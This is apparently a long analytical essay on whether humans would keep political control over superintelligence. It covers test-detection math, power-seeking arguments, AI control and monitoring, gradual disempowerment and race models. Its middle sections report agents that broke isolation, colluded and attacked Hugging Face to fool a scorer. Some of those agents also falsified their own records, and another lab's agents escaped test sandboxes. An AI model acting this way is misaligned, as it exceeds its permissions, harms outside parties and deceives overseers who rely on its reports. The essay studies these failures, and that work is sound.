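Tests could expose the difference, unless the system can tell that it is in a test. Let p be the developers' confidence, before testing, that a system is obedient, and let q be the chance that a disobedient system would pass anyway. If obedient systems always pass, then after a pass the developers' confidence should be

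p / (p + (1 − p)·q)

Suppose a builder is 50 per cent confident that a system is obedient before testing it, and that an obedient system would always pass. If a disobedient system would pass one time in ten, a pass raises the builder's confidence to 91 per cent. If it would pass nine times in ten because it usually recognises tests, a pass raises that confidence only to 53 per cent. More tests of the same kind would add little, since a system that recognises the first will probably recognise the others.

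### Why a system might resist correction

A system with slightly wrong aims would be manageable if it let people correct it. Aguirre's claim that control is adversarial rests on an argument that such a system might resist correction, because resources and freedom from shutdown help with almost any goal. Even if nobody gave it a desire for power, a system pursuing a goal also has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because the original goal would then probably go unmet.

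The argument works only if the system makes plans and acts on them. The system must also have goals about results in the world, not only about following rules or doing a task properly, and those goals must extend far enough into the future for gaining power to help. For example, a system that only aims to book a flight by noon would gain nothing from a coup that takes a month.

Even then, seizing power has to look better to the system than obeying. Let w be its chance of success. Let W, L and B be how good success, failure and obedience are by its own goals, and let c be how strongly it objects to the lying, theft or violence that an attempt would involve. It has a reason to try only if

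w·W + (1 − w)·L − c > B

Suppose that, to the system, taking power is worth 100, trying and failing is worth 0, and obeying is worth 60. If it has no objection to the methods, it should try only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. This is roughly why people with strong political opinions rarely attempt coups, since they would probably fail and they have tolerable lives to lose. But if the chance of success is 99 per cent, the system would be deterred only if its objection to the methods was worth at least 39, or if obeying was worth at least 99.

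The usual argument for AI takeover therefore depends a lot on the system being able to win easily. This dependence is a good reason to doubt predictions of takeover attempts by today's systems. It is a weaker reason to doubt them for superintelligence, though rival systems or good defences could still keep w low.

Another objection is that developers don't choose a system's goal at random, so it doesn't matter how many possible goals favour seizing power. Most possible strings of code don't calculate income tax, yet tax software works. Training might produce systems that value correction for its own sake, or that find deception and violence repugnant. This objection is fair, but it assumes that training can instil such values precisely enough. An assistant with an aversion to lying might still mislead people with true statements. A superintelligence could search through far more plans for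 one that its aversions don't cover.

The power-seeking argument gives a reason to expect training errors to matter more as systems become more capable, because an error that makes no difference at low w could be decisive at high w. The argument therefore gives no fixed probability that a system will rebel.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

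About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Without any human telling them to, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own programs on its servers and took some private data.

The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. The agents soon found other ways to get the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

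Many of the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but then returned to its goal. Another stopped because its instructions didn't cover real systems, then resumed when a fellow agent posted a message to go ahead, which it treated as permission. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

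Chin and colleagues argue that control requires both vertical alignment, where the parts of a system share the aims of whoever is in charge, and horizontal alignment, where the parts have aims compatible with each other's. The agents had a fair amount of horizontal alignment. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, though the agents also sometimes got in each other's way. Their loyalty to each other made them more dangerous because they had so little loyalty to OpenAI.

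The incident partly supports the power-seeking argument. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group later. They started with the narrow aim of passing a test and ended up seeking general-purpose power. But an agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have sacrificed it for the others, so their motives were more mixed than the simple argument suggests. The agents' disobedience was serious, but they didn't try to govern anyone, so the incident provides little evidence about s, the chance that disobedient systems would try to take over a government.

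The investigators also found that at least 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they studied contained falsified records of what the agent had done. All the cases they saw were small and fairly obvious, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". This is limited comfort, because the false entries appeared in the same transcripts the investigators were reading.

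The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which missed some of the tampering. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and had the right to remove non-public information. The terms also excluded the two questions that matter most here: how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

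One of the investigators drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra 2026). She wrote that the incident felt more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. Distance to takeover is hard to measure, and the remaining steps, gaining control of a company and then of armed force, could be much harder than the earlier ones. But she makes a strong narrower point that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and that the incident would have been much worse if they had been.

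The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. According to METR, Anthropic had reported that some of its agents broke out of isolated test environments to cheat on tasks.

### Signs that obedience is improving

Other results from the same months were more reassuring. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. The model was much less likely than other recent ones to exceed its limits or do things that are hard to reverse. Anthropic had also extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, which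 covered some of the conditions that had produced the trouble at OpenAI.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A low risk of harm does not imply obedience, because a disobedient system may be too weak to do much harm. The rating rests on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), whose first supporting claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would probably be bad at misbehaving secretly. The report also argues that severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from lesser kinds.

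Superintelligence would presumably be very good at acting covertly, so the first claim would no longer hold. The claim about hidden misalignment is more relevant here. Anthropic bases it on experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, and tests of the current ones. It acknowledges that it could be mistaken, because the models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

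A better-aligned model can still pose more risk. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says Anthropic considered this model, from earlier in 2026, its best-aligned up to then "by a significant margin", but also probably its greatest alignment risk. The model misbehaved less often but could do more damage when it did. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.8, another of its 2026 models, "very low". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique, argues that some of the company's reassurances went further than its evidence, but that this doesn't show the model to be unsafe.

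Outsiders have done only a little checking so far. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)*, on 20 October and describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

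In OpenAI's tests on the same kind of task, a model compromised infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also found that its monitors, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if they had been running on the tests involved. The monitors could detect the agents' plans because the agents wrote them down quite openly. OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, so they might do less well on a new kind of misbehaviour.

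Making agents a hundred times less likely to attack computer systems may still not be enough. If better instructions cut the share of agents that would attack from one in 100 to one in 10,000, about three out of 30,000 agents would still do it. In July, one agent's message was enough to start a board that hundreds of others joined.

### What present systems show about superintelligence

Developers can identify the causes of the 2026 failures and try to remove them. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and were rewarded for it. OpenAI had also given them impossible tasks without rewarding them for stopping. It now trains models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. If this works, much of the July behaviour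 will look like the result of bad incentives, which companies can fix, rather than something every capable system develops.

Some of that behaviour also came from a lack of ability. The agents misjudged the scorer and spent days on a pointless attack. A better-informed system would have known that it could just hand in its answer. It would still have been cheating, but there would have been no break-in to investigate. More capable systems may therefore cause fewer visible incidents without being more obedient.

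The fixes have this problem too. If a company trains a model on the misbehaviour it has found, the model may learn not to misbehave, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds that the company finds. Its test scores would improve either way. Developers can try to tell which it learned by reading its written reasoning, as OpenAI did, but this works only if the model reasons in words that people can follow and that reflect what it is going to do, and superintelligent systems might not.

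The successes depend on other conditions that may not last. People can still judge most of what current models do, so they can mostly tell good behaviour from bad when they score it. They would find this much harder with a plan that no human expert understood. They can also recover from a mistake. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the model, rebuilt its defences and put its largest planned training run on hold. A builder might not be able to recover from a superintelligence that disobeyed, so it might need a method that worked the first time on systems unlike any it had tested.

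So the failures and successes provide little direct evidence about superintelligence. But the failures show that ordinary commercial training can produce agents that knowingly break rules together, which is bad news for a builder that rushes ahead with the same methods. The successes show that developers can affect how much agents disobey. If nothing developers tried made a difference, there would be much more reason to think o is near zero.

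### Keeping each generation obedient

In the earlier illustration of recursion, if each generation of systems has a 95 per cent chance of passing obedience on to the next, the chance that it survives 20 generations is 36 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure that the last generation would obey, a builder would need about 99.5 per cent reliability at every step, because 0.995 to the power of 20 is about 0.9. No present test could establish that level of reliability for systems that don't exist yet.

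Those figures assume that each generation adds a separate risk of failure. The 5 per cent might instead be doubt about whether the method works at all. If there is a 95 per cent chance that it works for every generation and a 5 per cent chance that it works for none, the last generation has a 95 per cent chance of being obedient, however long the chain. The real odds are probably somewhere between the two, but they could be worse than both if making systems obedient gets harder as they get smarter. A long chain is a strong reason for pessimism only if new ways of failing keep appearing.

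Obedient systems could also help find faults before passing on the work. If checks caught four in five failures and the builder repaired them, the 5 per cent risk per generation would fall to 1 per cent, and the chance of obedience after 20 generations would rise from 36 to 82 per cent.

There is some evidence that AI can do this kind of work. In August 2026, a study reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures it targeted. That is encouraging for faults people have already identified, but a recursion would also need AI researchers to find faults nobody had listed, in systems more capable than themselves. AI checkers can fail even when they are looking for a known problem, as happened with the tools that missed some of the tampering in the Hugging Face transcripts.

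The checkers might also side with the systems they check. Cotra imagines disobedient agents recruiting newer and more capable models and trying to align them with the group instead of the company. The methods used to make models obedient would then spread disobedience. This is plausible because the July agents took orders from one another far too readily. A builder could reduce the danger by using checkers that were trained differently and can't communicate with the systems they check, but such isolation can fail, as it did in July.

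### An uncertain chance of obedience

The evidence doesn't support an o near zero for every builder. That would require a reason why no method could work, including untried methods and a recursion slow enough for people to inspect each step. The power-seeking argument comes closest to providing one, but it leaves open whether training can produce systems that accept correction. Its critics haven't shown that training can do this for superintelligence, and observations of weaker systems haven't settled the question.

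A high o has even less support. The companies with the most advanced models have recently lost control of some of them during tests. The most favourable assessments come from the same companies, and are favourable partly because the models' abilities are limited. If a builder raced through recursive self-improvement with the methods of 2026, a low o seems more likely than a high one.

An o of, say, 40 per cent could mean that luck and care decide each case, so that some builders succeed and others fail. It could also mean a 40 per cent chance that the common methods work for superintelligence, in which case nearly all builders using them would succeed or nearly all would fail. The second possibility gives some support to the claim that the builder's identity doesn't matter, but it leaves a substantial chance that the systems obey whoever builds them. To conclude that humans lose political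 control even then, someone would have to show that a builder whose systems obey it could not govern.

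## Does a builder whose systems obey still govern?

Unlike most fears about rogue AI, Aguirre's would remain even if a builder's systems obeyed it, because he also expects a low g, the chance that humans still govern if the systems obey. A coup by the builder would not lower g, because a human would still rule the country. For g to be low, people must end up with little to decide even though the systems obey.

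### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's slow chief executive heads a company that runs 50 times as fast as he does. While he sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. Another ten pass during his eight hours at the office. If he takes an hour to answer a question, the wait is 50 hours for whoever asked it.

Suppose each decision takes him half an hour, so he can make 16 in a working day. The company does ten weeks of business in that day, and an ordinary chief executive would have time for 800 decisions in ten weeks. Other people have to make the remaining 784, and somebody has to choose which 16 he makes.

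In Clark's account of the analogy, the staff mean well. They find ways to "route around" the chief executive so that the company can act without waiting for him, and authority gradually passes to them. This can happen without anyone disobeying him. If he told them to make the company succeed, they are arguably following his orders when they guess what he would want and act on it.

Aguirre attributes the loss of control to the speed gap, the chief executive's limited capacity to take in information, and the difference between the executive's goals and the company's. Obedient systems would not pursue their own goals against their builder's, so only speed and information matter for g.

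An obedient company would wait if he told it to, so its speed alone wouldn't end his control. He could close it whenever he left the office, and it would still do ten weeks' work every day. But a rival that worked around the clock would do three times as much, so he might not dare to close his. The speed gap is therefore most dangerous to a builder that can't pause without falling behind a rival.

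The shortage of attention is harder to fix, since he would still have time for only one decision in 50. But the heads of large organisations already make only a tiny share of the decisions. An American president never sees most of what the federal government does in his name. He governs because he sets the general policy, sees enough of the important cases and can reverse what he dislikes.

Those in charge may reverse a decision too late to undo its effects. Around 1800, a letter from the East India Company's directors in London took about six months to reach Calcutta. Their governor-general, Richard Wellesley, conquered large parts of India, often against their wishes. London recalled him in 1805, but the company kept most of the land. Even a more obedient governor would have been following orders written in reply to letters he had sent a year earlier.

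### From advice to dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power. In government, this would probably start with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. At this stage, politicians would still make the decisions, and a minister could still compare the AI systems' answers with what her own officials tell her.

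She may eventually stop objecting, with good reason. Suppose that, judged by her own aims, the adviser gets one proposal in 100 wrong. She objects to nine in ten of the wrong proposals, but also to one in ten of the right ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, she objects to 9 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 of the 990 right ones. Only 9 of her 108 objections, about 8 per cent, are justified. If the adviser improves to one mistake in 1,000, fewer than 1 per cent of her objections are justified.

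Given that record, a sensible minister would sign almost everything. She hasn't yet lost control, because she accepts the advice for the same reason people accept a good doctor's, and she could still refuse. But she gets less practice at judging proposals, and her officials have less reason to prepare alternatives.

People come to depend on AI systems as the systems take on more work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI systems that start by writing emails, then run complex projects, and finally manage departments and supply chains too large for any person to handle. Once work moves at the speed of AI, people need more AI to keep up.

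People then lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can start before AI can do a job, because firms and students stop investing in skills they expect it to replace. If a ministry stops hiring analysts, and its current ones are evenly spread over 35-year careers, it will lose half of them in about 17 years without dismissing anyone. The rest may have spent those years approving the AI's work instead of doing their own.

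By then, shutting the systems down may cost too much. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to a power grid, which a country can switch off only at immense cost. The higher the cost, the worse the faults a government will tolerate before it shuts the systems down. If a year without AI would cost a tenth of national income, for example, ministers will put up with any fault that does less damage than that.

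Each step makes the next more likely, and together they would produce the AI-dominated hybrid in which a cabinet signs whatever its advisers propose. But the later steps matter much less if the systems obey, because a minister who dislikes what a system is doing can tell it to do something else without having to shut it down. She could even order it to train new analysts, keep a human-run backup for essential services and hand work back to people over ten years. So a minister who depended completely on obedient systems could still govern, provided she knew what to tell them.

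### Many obedient systems with different owners

The minister can give orders only to systems that answer to her, while a bank's AI obeys the bank and a newspaper's obeys the newspaper. Kulveit and colleagues warn that society could drift from what people want even if every AI system follows its owner's instructions. No owner would have chosen that result, and none could reverse it alone.

They think governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments and markets can't function without people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and most governments are funded largely by taxes that people pay. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. The same might happen in a state funded by taxes on AI companies.

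One remedy is to tax those companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less to fear from ignoring the results.

This threatens popular control first, and human political control only if officials and company owners also lose their hold on the systems. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks and colleagues, expect competition to cause that loss. Their case rests mainly on incentives and historical parallels. To find out whether the drift is happening, they propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and the complexity of new laws.

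A builder with a decisive advantage would face less of this pressure because it would have no rival to keep up with. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a greater danger when several builders compete than when one has won. The winner would still have to understand what its systems were proposing.

### Directing experts nobody understands

Rulers have long directed people who knew more than they did. Kings who couldn't navigate a ship sent out navigators, and Harry Truman approved the use of a bomb whose physics he couldn't have explained. Company boards hire engineers and judge them by whether the product works. In each case, the people in charge chose the aim, looked at the result and could replace the expert.

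Obedient AI might make this easier. A minister could ask her AI adviser which parts of its plan she would object to if she fully understood it, and an obedient adviser would tell her. Few human officials would answer that question reliably. She could also have other AI systems check the answer. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that would argue for their interests and keep up with the pace of events. Voters with such delegates might follow a budget more closely than they do now.

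The essay *What Success Might Look Like* describes a hypothetical head of a superintelligence company, Alice, who can't follow the details of her company's research. Her assistant, Bob, is a copy of the company's superintelligence whose job is to look after her and carry out her plans. Alice is in much the same position as the slow chief executive, except that she has an excellent interpreter. But Bob is a copy of the system it reports on, so if that system overlooks something that matters to her, Bob probably will too.

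Even a perfectly honest adviser has to choose what to mention. Suppose there are 1,000 workable budgets and the minister has time to read three. The adviser settles most of the budget when it picks the three, however fairly it describes them. The minister can ask for three that differ as much as possible, or have one system argue for the poor and another for taxpayers. That would give her a real choice, though only among options someone else thought of.

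In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that this problem gets much worse when an AI's options no longer fit human concepts. Since nobody can give an example of an option that people can't conceive of, he imagines humans who faithfully serve ants. If the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use a fungicide, and many colonies die. If the humans may do anything that satisfies their urge to kill anteaters, they set up anteater farms to have more to kill.

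In another version, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything. They set up a council to interpret the ants' preferences, and it concludes that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. These humans are loyal and may even be right about what the ants would want, but the ants haven't made any of the decisions themselves.

The ants are in much the same position as Aguirre's fern. In one version of that analogy, Aguirre gives the fern a loyal AI that can ask it one question a week and has to make most judgements itself.

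But people can discuss things that ants and ferns can't. A voter who knows no chemistry can understand that a drug prevents a disease but makes one patient in 1,000 ill, and can decide whether to allow it. A superintelligence could describe many of its options by saying who would live longer, who would pay and what people could no longer do. Conitzer himself suggests that people who work on alignment may have in mind an AI much closer to humans than humans are to ants. If so, his argument is a warning about how wide the gap might become, and g could be quite high until the gap became that wide.

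### Rost's six tests

The comparison with kings and boards assumes that people could judge a superintelligence's work as they judge an engineer's. Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* denies this. It argues that delegation works because whoever delegates can monitor the expert, assess the results and take the job back. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, have their economists question the bank's reasoning, and replace its leaders. A superintelligent adviser would understand the legislators far better than they understood it.

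Rost imagines a single superintelligence with a limited constitutional role, such as checking compliance with treaties. It tries to do its job, and humans can legally suspend or dissolve the arrangement, which they must renew at regular intervals. He tries each of six tests on an existing institution, then applies them to this case.

| Test | What an institution must do to pass | Existing example | Rost's result for superintelligence |
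|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Justify its power in terms that citizens can assess | Computer risk scores in criminal sentencing | Fails, and a remedy would need new political theory |
| Accountability | Show its reasoning, answer questions and face penalties | Central banks | Falls short, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Accept correction and shutdown | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
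| Non-domination | Leave citizens able to contest and restrain it | European Commission | Fails, and a remedy would need new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Act only where lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |
| Resilience | Break down without bringing down everything else | Financial regulation since 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might repair it |

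Four of the six tests therefore end in what Rost calls structural failures, which come from the gap in ability rather than from a particular design. He thinks better institutions could repair two of them. One superintelligence would be a single point of failure, so several systems could check one another. Independent judges could enforce the limits of a superintelligence's job.

Those limits would come under constant pressure. Legislators who saw the system do well might give it more to do, one lawful vote at a time. In a crisis, it might exceed its powers and receive approval afterwards because it had succeeded. And because many problems span several subjects, a system in charge of treaties could find reasons to act on trade, energy and defence.

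Rost argues that safeguards which now work separately could fail together. Today, if a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and refuse to reappoint him. Suppose three independent checks each miss one serious fault in five. All three would miss the same fault less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if all three depend on the same people understanding the system, and those people don't, the three checks may be no better than one, in which case a fault would get through 20 per cent of the time.

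Rost's results may not imply a low g. Two of the four structural failures concern legitimacy and domination, and a dictatorship would also fail those tests, even though a human rules it. These failures show that government by superintelligence would be hard to justify to citizens, but they don't show that no human has the final say. The tests closest to human political control are accountability and corrigibility. Rost thinks technical progress might solve those problems, though he adds that the way the parts of accountability fail together looks partly structural.

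He also calls a gap in ability "radical" once the overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work. A radical gap therefore undermines oversight by definition. It remains an open question whether an obedient superintelligence that explained itself honestly would create such a gap.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Engineers might solve the first problem, but he expects superintelligence to pose the second, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that humans can't. He accepts that his verdict on legitimacy would change if the only problem turned out to be that people can't see the reasoning.

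Citizens might also judge a system by its record, as patients judge a surgeon. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but he sees two problems. The system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and it could influence the statistics people use to judge it. An obedient system wouldn't manipulate the figures against its builder's wishes, so the first problem is more serious here. If a superintelligence reorganised the whole economy, voters could see whether they were better off than before, but not whether another plan would have served them better. Voters can't judge alternative plans very well now either, but they still remove governments.

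In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to keep advice separate from decisions. In *State v. Loomis*, it let judges use a commercial program's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, even though the company kept its method secret. The estimate could inform the sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks this rule works as long as judges can still form their own opinion. If the program were almost always right, a judge might find it hard to explain why she had ignored it.

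### How low g would have to be

Let u be the chance that the humans in charge understand enough to know when to refuse, and let r be the chance that a refusal would stand if they made one. Then, roughly,

g = u·r

Obedience is a strong reason to expect a high r, although competition could lower it by putting those who refuse at too great a disadvantage. If r is 80 per cent and u is 50 per cent, g is 40 per cent. With the same r, g would fall below 5 per cent only if u were below about 6 per cent.

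Aguirre's fern has a u of almost zero. The slow chief executive has a higher one, because he can understand what he is told and only lacks the time to hear it all. People who owned an obedient superintelligence would probably be somewhere between the two, but nobody has evidence of where. Their position could also get worse as the systems improved, so a builder might govern for some years and then stop. The arguments for a low g describe a serious danger, but they don't show that a builder whose systems obey would almost certainly stop governing.

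### Choosing to hand over

People might also keep the ability to govern but decide to give it up. After 20 years of excellent advice, voters could conclude that the adviser should run the country.

Citizens who handed government to an AI would lose political control only if they couldn't take the power back. Rost recalls that Rome appointed Cincinnatus dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. He had a six-month limit but finished in 16 days and resigned, and Rome went back to its usual government. If citizens voted every ten years on whether to keep an AI government, and a "no" would really remove it, they would still have the final say even if they always voted "yes".

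A permanent handover is different because the vote for it would be the last act of self-government. If only people over 18 could vote, then 50 years later everyone under 68 would have had no say, and the consent of their parents or grandparents wouldn't give them any control.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. As Rost explains, an uncontrolled power to interfere counts as domination even if nobody uses it. On this view, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

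In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck argues that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. He and Pettit could agree about who would be in charge, since Luck is asking whether losing freedom would be so bad. His argument may be a reason to accept a handover, but it isn't a reason to think humans would still govern after one.

In *Symbiosis, not alignment* (2023), Simon Friederich argues that AI which always tried to do what its operators wanted would give them a catastrophic amount of power. If liberal democracies allow such powerful AI at all, he proposes that they develop it over generations as a project of the whole society, so that it exists in symbiosis with people instead of obeying an operator.

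Symbiosis would remove the human master whom everyone else would have to fear, which is an advantage by Pettit's standard, but it could put the AI in his place. Citizens would be free in Pettit's sense only if they shared real control over the arrangement, including the power to change it. Without that control, they would have handed power to the AI, even if they did so slowly and with good intentions.

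Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 post that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He strongly believed that AI could give all humans more agency, but thought this would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". In a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that the present path was "not inevitable".

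Wang also found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than they are. So he doesn't seem to think people could govern through such a system, and his optimism about avoiding a handover makes more sense if the industry never lets AI get that far ahead. He mentioned that Mark Zuckerberg had asked all AI companies to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving customers rather than on recursive self-improvement.

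Common Dreams reported that the statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of the post but complained that Wang gave no hint of the alternative path. Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. Fithian suggested that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that the United States negotiate a deal with China.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why a single company or country would find it hard to leave the default path on its own. Rules that keep people in charge of important decisions usually reduce the benefits of AI, and the greater the loss, the more reason people have to evade the rules. If only some countries adopted such rules, the richest and most powerful states could end up as those whose people had the least control.

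## Are some builders likelier to keep control than others?

Keeping people in charge slows a builder down, and some builders have more time to spare than others. A builder with a two-year lead can stop for six months to test its systems and stay ahead, but a two-week lead would be lost. Builders also differ in how much risk they accept and in who can stop them. If these differences change the odds of keeping control by much, it matters who builds superintelligence.

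### What could differ between builders

The table shows how six differences could change o, the chance that the systems obey, or g, the chance that humans still govern if the systems obey.

| Difference | How it could change o | How it could change g |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over rivals | A long lead leaves time for safety work | The builder can refuse its systems' advice without falling behind |
| Caution | A careful builder tests each generation and takes smaller steps | Officials have time to learn what the systems are doing |
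| Secrecy | It makes theft harder, but fewer outsiders can find faults | Fewer people outside the project learn enough to question it |
| Internal checks | Staff can stop a dangerous training run | Someone can challenge a proposal before the leader signs it |
| Legal accountability | Fear of lawsuits gives the builder a reason to look for faults | Courts and legislators keep some power to refuse |
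| National, corporate or joint | Mostly through the other five | A joint project gives more governments a say |

A national project could end the race between domestic companies by merging them, though foreign governments might find it more threatening than a company. A company has to answer to courts, but also to shareholders who may want it to hurry. A joint project would have fewer rivals, but its members might argue for weeks over whether to shut a system down.

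A builder's nationality is a poor guide to most of what affects whether it would keep control. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has announced a policy of global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. Another American president might be far more careful.

### How a race uses up caution

Even a careful builder may take risks if it fears losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as planned with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

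Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Another parameter, µ, sets how much skill matters relative to cutting corners, and when it is large, skill matters more.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If they all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s·e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

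s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both would do better if they agreed on complete safety, since each would still win half the time, with no risk of disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then give the teams more information. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer risks if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The next table gives the chance of disaster under their formulas when µ is 2.

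| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, more teams can make the race safer because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

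More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A leader that learns of a close rival has a reason to cut corners, and so does a team that learns it is weak. This is a problem for people who want AI companies to be open about their progress, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

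In the version without information, every team chooses the same level of safety, so the odds of disaster are the same whoever wins, which is one form of the claim that the builder's identity makes no difference. The odds are the same because all the teams are in the same race, and they would change for every team if there were fewer teams or less enmity. In the public version, the winner's identity matters only through the size of its lead.

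The model also assumes that any team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI completely safe, which Aguirre would deny. Let k be the chance of obedience when a builder takes every possible precaution, so that o = k·s. Raising the builder's care, s, from 0.2 to 0.8 raises o from 18 to 72 per cent if k is 90 per cent, but only from 1 to 4 per cent if k is 5 per cent. Differences in caution therefore matter much only if the most cautious builder has a decent chance of making an AI that obeys.

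### Why a valuable prize makes racing dangerous

An American official might accept all this and still think that losing to China would be worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to this argument for racing, which assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. The paper doesn't defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to go badly.

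A rival government that shared these assumptions would see the American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. It might also steal the research, as Soviet spies did from the original Manhattan Project. Theft would let the rival keep pace, but security good enough to prevent it would give the rival more reason to attack. The rival might wait if it thought it could win the race, but the race would then be too close to leave any time for safety.

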